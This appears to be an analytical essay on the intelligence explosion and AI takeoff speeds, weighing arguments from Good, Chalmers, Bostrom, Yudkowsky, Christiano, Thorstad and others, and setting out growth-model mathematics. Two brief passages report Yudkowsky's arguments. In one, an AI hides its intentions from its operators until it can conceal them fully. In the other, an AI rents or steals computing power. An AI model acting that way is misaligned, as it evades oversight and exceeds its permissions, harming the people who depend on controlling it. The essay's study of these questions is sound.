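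### From Good to Chalmers

Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Written as separate steps, his reasoning goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
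3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones still, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows from the definition and step 2. Good left step 4 unstated, and most of the later argument is about it.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used three premises:

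1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Each of Chalmers's premises holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His argument for a singularity is therefore compatible with a takeoff lasting forty years and does not establish a hard takeoff.

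Chalmers supported the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, one that developers can easily improve. If they produce human-level AI by training a program, they can improve the training or run it for longer. Copying a human brain is not an extendible method, because a more exact copy is no cleverer than the original. A critic could reject the premise by saying that human intelligence is close to a ceiling, but Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach one.

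He used a separate argument about hardware to predict even faster progress. If chip designers double the speed of computers every two years, and AI systems running on those computers then take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. But this works only if every part of the cycle speeds up together, and a chip factory does not run faster because the engineers who designed its products think faster.

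### Does each gain produce an equal gain?

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor that is 10% more intelligent, then after 49 generations the machines are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first one. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines still improve in every generation, as Good's fourth step requires, but they never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first one.

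Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. As evidence, he pointed out that Alan Turing's design ability exceeded an average person's by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that this evidence is much too weak. Turing's work is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show whether returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Thorstad also noted that the example switches between intelligence and design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

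Thorstad argued that research gets harder because the easiest discoveries are made first, just as the easiest fish in a pond are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad thought the problems themselves become harder, so AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty.

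This is good evidence that an explosion is not guaranteed, but it does not rule one out. In a feedback loop, better AI also supplies more research effort, and the outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Thorstad acknowledged that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. Economists have tried to estimate the size of those returns.

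### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put the same contest into a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the AI system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. As the AI improves, it supplies more of the effort itself. Bostrom called the point where it supplies much of the total the "crossover", according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online discussion of his chapter on the subject.

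To see the effect of recalcitrance, suppose the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. Suppose also that it starts improving at a speed that would double its intelligence in 18 months if that speed never changed.

| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Time to double | Time to grow tenfold | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | 18 months | 13.5 years | About 1,500 years |
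| Rises with the square root | 15 months | 6.5 years | 92 years |
| Stays constant | 12.5 months | 3.5 years | 10 years |
| Falls in inverse proportion | 9 months | 16 months | Just under 18 months |

Growth is linear in the top row because the extra effort and extra difficulty cancel out. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and falling recalcitrance gives hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at 18 months.

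*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) criticizes Bostrom for neglecting the possibility that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system further, rises with intelligence. This could happen if a system makes the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one. Benthall showed that if effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth settles to a constant rate instead of exploding. He did not show that recalcitrance actually rises this way.

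Bostrom used the history of computing to argue for falling recalcitrance. If capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, the effort needed for each additional unit of capacity must have fallen as fast as capacity rose. Under the same assumption, if an AI adds its own effort, equal at first to everyone else's, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and reaches infinity in 18.

Thorstad replied that effort had not been constant. Keeping chip progress on schedule from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort, so he concluded that recalcitrance had risen. But the formula defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of improvement, whereas the eighteenfold figure is effort per doubling. At one doubling every two years, capacity grew about three millionfold over the period, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many units as one at the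 start. Effort per unit therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence grew in step with hardware, and research effort grew in step with intelligence, growth would still be hyperbolic.

So Thorstad's case depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He pointed out that transistor counts on the best chips rose 33-millionfold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. The chess and Go examples are weaker than the weather one because those ratings are logarithmic. A 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in the odds. Weather prediction supports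 him better because useful warning is measured in days, which is a linear scale.

Chalmers anticipated this problem. He wrote that for any measure of intelligence that makes the argument work, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps its logarithm, that makes it fail. He therefore offered a version that doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. It needs only some ability, such as programming, that helps its owner create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others we care about, such as scientific reasoning. This version is harder to dismiss as wordplay and much easier to test.

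### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden takeoff

Chalmers left open how fast an intelligence explosion would be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued that it would probably be fast because of what he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI would use its intelligence to improve its own programs or obtain more computing power, then use the added intelligence to do so again.

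He explained the idea with the first controlled nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, just enough to sustain the reaction. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of an explosion thus depends on both how long each round takes and how much it returns. Similarly, an investment that returns 0.1 percent every hour, compounded, grows about 6,300-fold in a year, which is far more than one that returns a hundredfold annually.

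Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. If returns are very poor, the process stalls. For example, if improvement grows with the logarithm of effort, 1,000 units of work might yield 3 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 3 would raise the yield only to 3.001. If returns are slightly better than break-even, AI speeds up the economy gradually. If returns are high and quick, one system goes far beyond human ability before anyone builds another chip factory. He expected the third outcome but left open whether the climb to superintelligence would take seconds or years.

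His main evidence was human evolution. If intelligence became much harder to improve at each stage, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection produced these improvements from random mutations, without foresight, and the brains it improved could not redesign themselves. An AI that understood its own design should make similar gains faster, and its progress should speed up as it improved.

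The fossil record is weak evidence about the slope, as Yudkowsky partly admitted. The most impressive gains all come from one species, and selection pressure probably increased along the way, which could hide diminishing returns. He also discussed the possibility that humans made a one-time gain when they became able to accumulate knowledge across generations. If so, the short step from ape to human may not be repeatable. AI developers have already drawn on that knowledge by training their systems on human writing. Christiano separately objects that developers are trying to produce useful intelligence, whereas evolution was not optimizing for it.

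Software has advantages that apes lacked, because developers can copy a trained system as soon as they have one and run the copies on faster machines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel restated this part of the case in 2026. He estimated that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people and that, because they also work nights and weekends, each automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human. He expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers.

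Thorstad objected that a single bottleneck can hold back the whole loop. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the process runs only ten times as fast. Fifty times as much thinking will not produce fifty times as many results if researchers spend much of the week waiting for experiments. Even so, a tenfold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong reason to doubt a takeoff in days, but much less so for one that takes a few years.

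Yudkowsky answered that an intelligent agent looks for ways around obstacles. It would first improve its code, then rent or steal existing computing power, and put off slow investments such as chip factories. If large amounts of hardware were already available when a better algorithm arrived, the algorithm could spread across that hardware at once. Bostrom similarly suggested that a new human-level AI might improve quickly by reading a whole library.

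A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why anyone would have left these resources unused. A developer does not need human-level AI to buy more chips or train a program on more text, so weaker systems should already have used up the easy gains. This largely happened with text, as companies trained language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far from human level. The hardware argument still holds in a narrower form, because companies own enormous numbers of chips, and a new algorithm that used them much better would take effect without any construction.

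Yudkowsky also expected that a system improving itself without human help would either stall or break through, with only a narrow range between. But in practice, people and AI systems improve AI together, so the machines' share of the work can rise gradually from almost none to almost all of it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord found that growth to infinity in finite time is harder to get than recent economic models suggest, and that the length of each round of improvement is pivotal. If designing, training and testing a new system always takes at least a week, for example, at most 52 rounds fit into a year, and the total gain stays finite however much each round adds. Growth could still be faster than exponential, for instance if successive rounds gained 10%, then 20%, then 30%. Ord's result therefore counts against the mathematical singularity, but still allows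 for a takeoff too fast for governments to follow.

### One project or a whole economy

Yudkowsky expected the explosion to be local, meaning inside one project. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives the usual reason: a self-improving AI gains a compounding advantage over its rivals, and outsiders might not notice at first because the AI needs few outside inputs.

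Robin Hanson attacked this step in a blog debate with Yudkowsky that began in late 2008. He argued that capable minds depend more on many separate pieces of knowledge than on a few deep insights. In his view, different teams build those pieces, then sell, share or leak them, so progress spreads through an economy and one project rarely gets far ahead. Yudkowsky replied that a few insights into the architecture of a mind could matter more than all that knowledge, and that AI systems with different designs might be unable to exchange what they had learned.

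Hanson expected fast change. He had already written a model of an economy in which computers run copies of human brains and output doubles within months. Yudkowsky complained that the model left out minds more intelligent than any human. Hanson answered that every model omits important factors, and that leaving one out does not mean its effect is negligible.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the subject in October 2017, after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. The program started with only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself. After three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had improved by doing without centuries of human Go knowledge, the kind of accumulated content that was supposed to prevent sudden gains. Hanson thought that success at one unusually simple task was little evidence of how many tools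 a system would need to do everything people do.

Hanson was right that Go is a special case. A computer can play millions of games and know at once who won each, so the program could generate its own training data. Patel thinks AI research is largely like Go in this respect, because computers can check the results and give AI systems thousands of rounds of practice, as they have in mathematics. That seems right for a task such as making code run faster, but it is much less clear for a new training method, whose value at full scale may show only after a long and expensive run.

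Later language models don't fully match either side's expectations. Their basic learning method is compact and general, as Yudkowsky expected, but much of their ability comes from human writing, and several companies have built similarly capable models within months of one another. So far, the small gap between companies favours Hanson's view that no single project would pull far ahead, though it can't show what would happen after AI systems take over the research.

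### Intelligence and its surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, disputed an assumption shared by Good, Chalmers and Yudkowsky, that intelligence resides in the brain alone. He argued that it also depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that a human who grew up without other people would not become a capable adult. He wrote that most of our problem-solving ability is in our tools, books and institutions, so a better brain in the same surroundings would soon reach their limits. He added that science already improves itself, by producing instruments and knowledge for further science, yet needs ever more people and money to keep up a steady pace.

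*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", the ability to solve problems with the help of technology. A modern engineer can do things that were impossible ten thousand years ago, and no one thinks a better brain is the main reason.

But brains matter too, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home, surrounded by human tools and language, doesn't grow up to do science. An AI also starts with most of the surroundings Chollet had in mind, because it can read books, use software and send messages to people. His argument is a much stronger case against a lone machine quickly getting far beyond its civilisation than against a million machine researchers speeding up that civilisation's progress from within.

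Chollet also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems, and concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is highly regular and nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here, because the theorem applies equally to humans, who still do well at many things they did not evolve to do.

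Benthall reached a conclusion close to Chollet's by a different argument. He treated an AI as a system that makes predictions and could improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or collecting better data. Accuracy cannot improve beyond perfection, and the hardware limits speed. In his model, starting assumptions are by definition whatever the system did not learn from data, so it cannot improve them intelligently. Further improvement therefore requires more hardware or data, which must come from outside the system. This argument counts against the idea that an AI could become superintelligent by rewriting itself in isolation. It does not show how close present systems are to the limits, and an AI with internet access and money could obtain more hardware and data.

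### The burden of proof

Thorstad argues that sustained accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude is an extraordinary claim, so it starts with a low probability and needs many excellent reasons in its favour. On this view, defenders of the singularity have to do more than answer objections or show that such growth is possible.

Yudkowsky thought the burden of proof was more evenly shared, because negating any argument for an explosion gives an argument against one. Predicting no explosion also requires a claim about returns to research at levels nobody has observed. Thorstad's demand is fair when someone claims that capabilities will grow a thousandfold in days, or that an explosion is nearly certain. It is less persuasive against the claim that a takeoff lasting several years has a modest probability, because such a takeoff requires growth that is much less unusual.

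El Louadi (2025) took the sceptical case further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that sixty years after Good's paper nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, that people had originated every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that costs were rising as returns fell. His evidence for falling returns is poor. He cited annual gains on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research and development rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top. Good was wrong to expect an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but the absence of an explosion so far does not refute his argument, which applies only once a machine can outdo its designers.

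### Which premises are measurable

Most of the disputed premises are empirical, though researchers can test some of them only over the range that AI has already covered.

| Premise | How researchers could test it |
|---|---|
| AI can match human researchers | Give both the same research projects, with the same time and computing power |
| Better AI is better at designing AI | Compare successive models on the same design tasks |
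| Each gain leads to an equal or larger one | Compare growth in research effort with growth in algorithmic efficiency |
| Each round of improvement is short | Record how long it takes to design, train and test a new model |
| No bottleneck stops the process | Speed up one part of the work and see how much the whole speeds up |
| One project can pull far ahead | Track the gap between the leading companies |
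| People or machines will choose to continue | No test, since this depends on future decisions |

Chalmers thought that the last premise was the most likely to fail, because people might prevent the explosion or the machines might decline to create their successors. The third premise is difficult because current measurements give the returns to research only at the present level of AI, and those returns may be higher or lower at ten times that level. Thorstad objected that the Turing example samples a single point on a long curve, and the same objection applies equally to the data on drugs, crops and chips.

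## The argument for a gradual takeoff, and its critics

Paul Christiano expects AI to transform the world within a few years, but in stages that everyone can see. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats him as the successor to Hanson, who argued for a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky in 2008. Hanson based his argument on how knowledge spreads through an economy. In the 2018 post that introduced his test based on world output, Christiano argued mainly from the incentives of the people who build AI.

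### Slightly worse AI comes first

Written as separate steps, his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse.
2. The slightly worse AI will still be extremely useful, so competing developers will build it and put it to work as soon as they can.
3. The same is true of the AI before that one, and so on back to present systems.
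4. So when the excellent AI arrives, weaker systems will already have sped up research and the economy, and it will add only a modest step.

Step 1 is close to a truism, and most of the dispute concerns step 2. Christiano supported step 2 with an argument about investment, which he and Yudkowsky discuss. If investors would pay some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worth paying half as much for one that could merely transform the world, because its owner would make huge profits for six months. A developer who waits for the finished system loses to a rival who sells the nearly finished one. Christiano also expected generality, the ability to learn almost anything, to appear first in a weak and clumsy form, because if it is very useful, designers will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it.

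Christiano contrasted this with a fast takeoff in which economic growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Suppose instead that the growth rate of world output doubles every year, from 3% to 6%, 12%, 24% and 48%. This takeoff is slow by his test, because output more than doubles over the last four of those years, before it first doubles in a single year. Yet the economy goes from ordinary growth to roughly doubling annually in only five years.

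Governments would have some time to understand what was happening, but only a few years, and Christiano warned that they could easily fail without preparation. He also did not think a slow takeoff was clearly safer, since some plans for controlling AI work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

### How often technologies jump

If past technologies rarely improved in sudden jumps, that would be a reason to expect the same of AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for such jumps and measured each one by how many years early it came. For example, suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the machine is a discontinuity of 95 years.

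The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years' progress, calling them large if they were at least a hundred years and robust if they judged that the jump clearly broke with the earlier trend. In 38 trends they found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large but only 14 were both large and robust. These 14 came from ten events and occurred in 12 of the trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 37 trends and the same ten events.

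| Development | Measure | Years of earlier progress gained at once |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload | 351 |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | Airspeed record | 19 |
| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | No jump over 10 |
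| Chess programs, 1984 to 2018 | Elo rating | No jump over 10 |

AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it studied, but it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so that share is an upper bound for similar technologies. The figures also depend on which curve the researchers extended. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the growth was hyperbolic.

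A more serious problem for the comparison with AI is that the study measures jumps in years of progress. In a field where performance doubles every six months, a sudden sixteenfold gain equals only two years of progress, so AI Impacts would not have counted it, even though it might matter a great deal. The study is therefore better evidence that jumps equal to a century of progress are unusual than that AI will give its developers much warning.

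Its most useful result for Christiano is that jumps were more common in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, than in trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the cotton one person could gin in a day. Of the 16 single-feature trends, 13 had a jump and 11 had a large one. Of the six trends closer to a product's purpose, two had a jump and none had a large one. Christiano's argument implies this pattern, because people work hardest on what they want. But six trends are very few, and the count leaves out two apparent thousand-year jumps in cotton ginning that may only reflect poor records.

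Nuclear weapons don't fit the pattern neatly. The atomic bomb changed the war because it was light enough for one aircraft to carry, regardless of its cost. AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, which seems to support the gradualists, but that measure leaves out weight.

### What human evolution shows about AI

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is the human species. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of their impact. Christiano's objection that evolution, unlike AI developers, was not optimising for usefulness also applies here, because a quantity can jump if nobody is optimising it, even while the one being optimised changes smoothly.

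Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, saying that Christiano had explained why AI might develop differently but had not derived a curve for how it would develop. He also thought that evolution shows what kinds of design are possible, whatever it was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet the brains it shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. In his view, a small change to a fairly narrow mind can therefore produce a very general one, and an AI project might come across a similar change.

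I think Yudkowsky is right that the human case shows such a jump is possible, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will make one.

Yudkowsky himself noted that systems such as GPT-3, which learn shallow patterns from very large datasets, follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did. Companies have since sold several generations of language models that were plainly worse than people at much of the work the models did. This matches Christiano's prediction, at least for the range of ability AI has covered so far.

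### Small differences with large effects

Yudkowsky also denied that an AI with 95% of the technology would have anything like 95% of the effect. He wrote that no company with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas has a tenth of Amazon's value, and that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. These examples concern single firms and products, in markets where the leader tends to take most of the business. Christiano's argument is about the whole industry, and Yudkowsky granted that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their greatest invention.

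His example of concealment is harder to answer. An AI that could hide only 95% of what its actions meant would expect its operators to catch it, so it would do nothing suspicious, while an AI that was certain of hiding everything could act. The weaker system would exist, as Christiano's first step requires, but nobody would see a weaker version of the attack before the attack itself.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most sharply about self-improvement. Christiano wrote that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that feedback loops do not work that way, and returned to his comparison with a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones, the population shrinks to almost nothing after 10,000 rounds, but if each leads to 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. He thought the mediocre stage might come only a month, or even an hour, before the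 great one.

But a pile can also give warning. When an outside source keeps supplying neutrons to a pile below the threshold, the pile multiplies them by 1/(1 − k), where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The multiple is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. In AI development, human researchers correspond to the outside source. If AI's own contribution rose gradually toward the threshold, progress would become many times faster before it could sustain itself without people. Whether that warning lasted for years or days would depend on how quickly AI's contribution rose, which we can't determine from investors' incentives or reactor physics.

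### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for predictions that would test their views before it was too late, and found very few. Yudkowsky expected business as usual until a sudden end, while Christiano expected smooth trends throughout, so both tended to forecast the next few years by extending the same trends. They disagreed about whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before the end. Christiano was willing to bet that it would, and suggested that Yudkowsky could win if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. The bet would be settled so late that the winner would have little time to benefit.

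Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano's first estimates were far lower, but he raised them to 8% after looking at past problems and finding that four correct solutions were sometimes enough for gold. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

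In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six Olympiad problems within the time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the Olympiad's coordinators graded its answers and gave it 35 out of 42 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced that its model had solved the same five. A commenter on Christiano's post later wrote that the prediction market on the bet had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the result. Both models missed problem 6, the hardest that year, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen in 2025.

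Christiano wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He reasoned that such a result would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI more than the steady growth of machine learning does. But he thought the bet revealed little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extrapolate.

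A note on the page for the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, evidently written by Christiano before the result, gives more reasons for his low figure. He had mainly pictured a traditional theorem prover getting lucky in an easy year, and thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He judged that public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

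Yudkowsky made the better forecast, but this is weak evidence for a hard takeoff. He gave a gold medal about twice the probability that Christiano did, so the result should at most double the odds on his view. Christiano's 8% was also close to the 8.6% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave in 2022, so people who didn't share his theory of takeoff made the same mistake. The medal also may not mark a jump in AI's abilities. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the unsolved one was much harder than any it had solved.

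### Slow adoption

Christiano expected the time needed to put AI to use to shrink gradually as AI improved. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would have much visible effect on the economy before the end. He wrote that countries could already raise output enormously by opening their borders and building more houses, but that the law forbids this and would also forbid AIs to build the houses. On this view, most delays come from regulation and bureaucracy, and better AI would not remove them unless it were powerful enough to ignore the rules.

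In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised their work, which took about forty years. Hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes are dangerous also have good reason to adopt AI slowly.

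By "normal," Narayanan and Kapoor mean that people and institutions can keep control of AI and adapt to it. A normal technology can still be important, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal. They also think there is a limit to how fast AI products can improve, because developers need experience from real use to make them reliable. Self-driving car companies, for example, had to collect evidence of safety on real roads before they could expand the service.

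This is a strong argument against Christiano's prediction that growth will rise early, and against any forecast that assumes laboratory results lead directly to economic growth. It is weaker as an argument that superintelligence is far away. Businesses took a long time to adopt electricity, but electric motors did not help anyone invent better motors at an ever faster pace.

In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave a different argument for a gentle takeoff. He wrote that the takeoff had already started, and that people get used to each new ability so quickly that wonders become routine. In his account, progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but it is one smooth curve. Any exponential curve looks this way from every point along it, so the description doesn't show how fast the change will be.

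Altman's essay also allows for progress that is not gentle by most definitions. He described scientists' use of AI to speed up AI research as an early form of recursive self-improvement, and raised the possibility of doing a decade of research in a year or even a month. People might adapt happily to that, but governments would have very little time to respond. Altman's reassurance also warrants some caution because he runs a company that needs the public to accept its products.

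### Fast inside laboratories, slow outside

AI developers face few of the obstacles that slow the adoption of AI in hospitals and factories. They can give a new model to their own researchers on the day they finish it, much of the model's work is writing and running code, and no regulator has to approve each improvement to a training program. For much the same reason, Yudkowsky expected research prototypes to be far ahead of any product on the market.

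Slow adoption could even widen the gap between the newest AI systems and those in use. Suppose hospitals take five years to approve an AI system. At today's pace of research, the systems they use are five years out of date. If AI makes research ten times as fast and approval still takes five years, those systems will lag by as much progress as now takes fifty years.

AI research still depends partly on adoption, because laboratories need money for chips and electricity. If customers are slow to adopt AI, revenue may grow too slowly to pay for the next round of experiments, and investors may lose patience. Slow adoption can therefore slow research that depends on ever larger computers, but it has much less effect on research into better algorithms for computers the laboratories already own.

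*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a sequence in which different parts of the world speed up at different times. It estimates that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort. It argues that once AI can do the work of researchers, AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

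| Stage | What speeds up | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software explosion | AI systems find better algorithms and training methods | Computing power for experiments, and how hard new ideas are to find |
| Technology explosion | AI systems make discoveries in other fields | Physical experiments, trials and the construction of prototypes |
| Industrial explosion | Robots and automated factories build more robots and factories | Materials, energy, land and the time it takes to build |

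A software explosion could begin first because it needs no new factories. AI systems could then design better drugs, materials and robots, but experiments would still be limited by physical processes such as the growth of cell cultures. An industrial explosion would take longer still, since even fully automated factories need time to build new factories.

If the stages come in this order, a takeoff could be hard inside the laboratories and soft everywhere else. AI might go from human level to superintelligence in months, while world output, which Christiano's test measures, showed nothing unusual for years. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about how quickly hospitals and factories change but wrong about how much time governments have. But if better algorithms soon become too hard to find without more computing power, the software explosion would stall until someone built more chips,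 and AI research would have to wait for the slow parts of the economy.

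## What growth models say about the speed of takeoff

Better AI speeds up research, but research gets harder as the easy ideas run out. To work out which effect wins, economists adapt a model of technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995. Its central equation is:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × R^a

A is the level of software, meaning how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a gives the returns to effort. When a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and when it is lower, some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When b is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, so A's percentage growth keeps falling.

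### When the loop accelerates

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × R^a / A^b

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(a−b)

The growth rate rises with A only if a is larger than b, or equivalently if r = a/b is greater than 1. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

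In an example with b = 1, the first doubling of A takes 12 months. If r = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. The doublings take 12 months, 10.4 months, 9.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 7.7 years. If r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the series has no finite sum.

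| Improvement in software | Years needed, r = 0.8 | Years needed, r = 1 | Years needed, r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32-fold | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 |
| About 1,000-fold | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |
| About 1 million-fold | 101 | 20 | 7.2 |
| Infinite | Never | Never | 7.7 |

Every figure in the table is proportional to the length of the first doubling, which is assumed to be twelve months. If there were enough AI researchers to cut that to one month, software would improve a thousandfold in about 20 months even with r = 0.8. So although an r below 1 rules out a runaway process, it doesn't guarantee a soft takeoff.

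The speed also depends on b. With b = 0.5 and r still at 1.2, each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and all the doublings together take about 15 years instead of 7.7.

In this model, the number of researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a labour explosion. It treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

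### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r from a period when humans did the research. If software efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates, the equation implies that r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. A field where efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice has an r of 1.5. Applying such an estimate to a takeoff assumes that extra AI researchers would help as much as extra human ones did.

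Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied this idea to several kinds of software, using statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. For chess, they measured how the computing power that the program Stockfish needed to play at a given level fell over time. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

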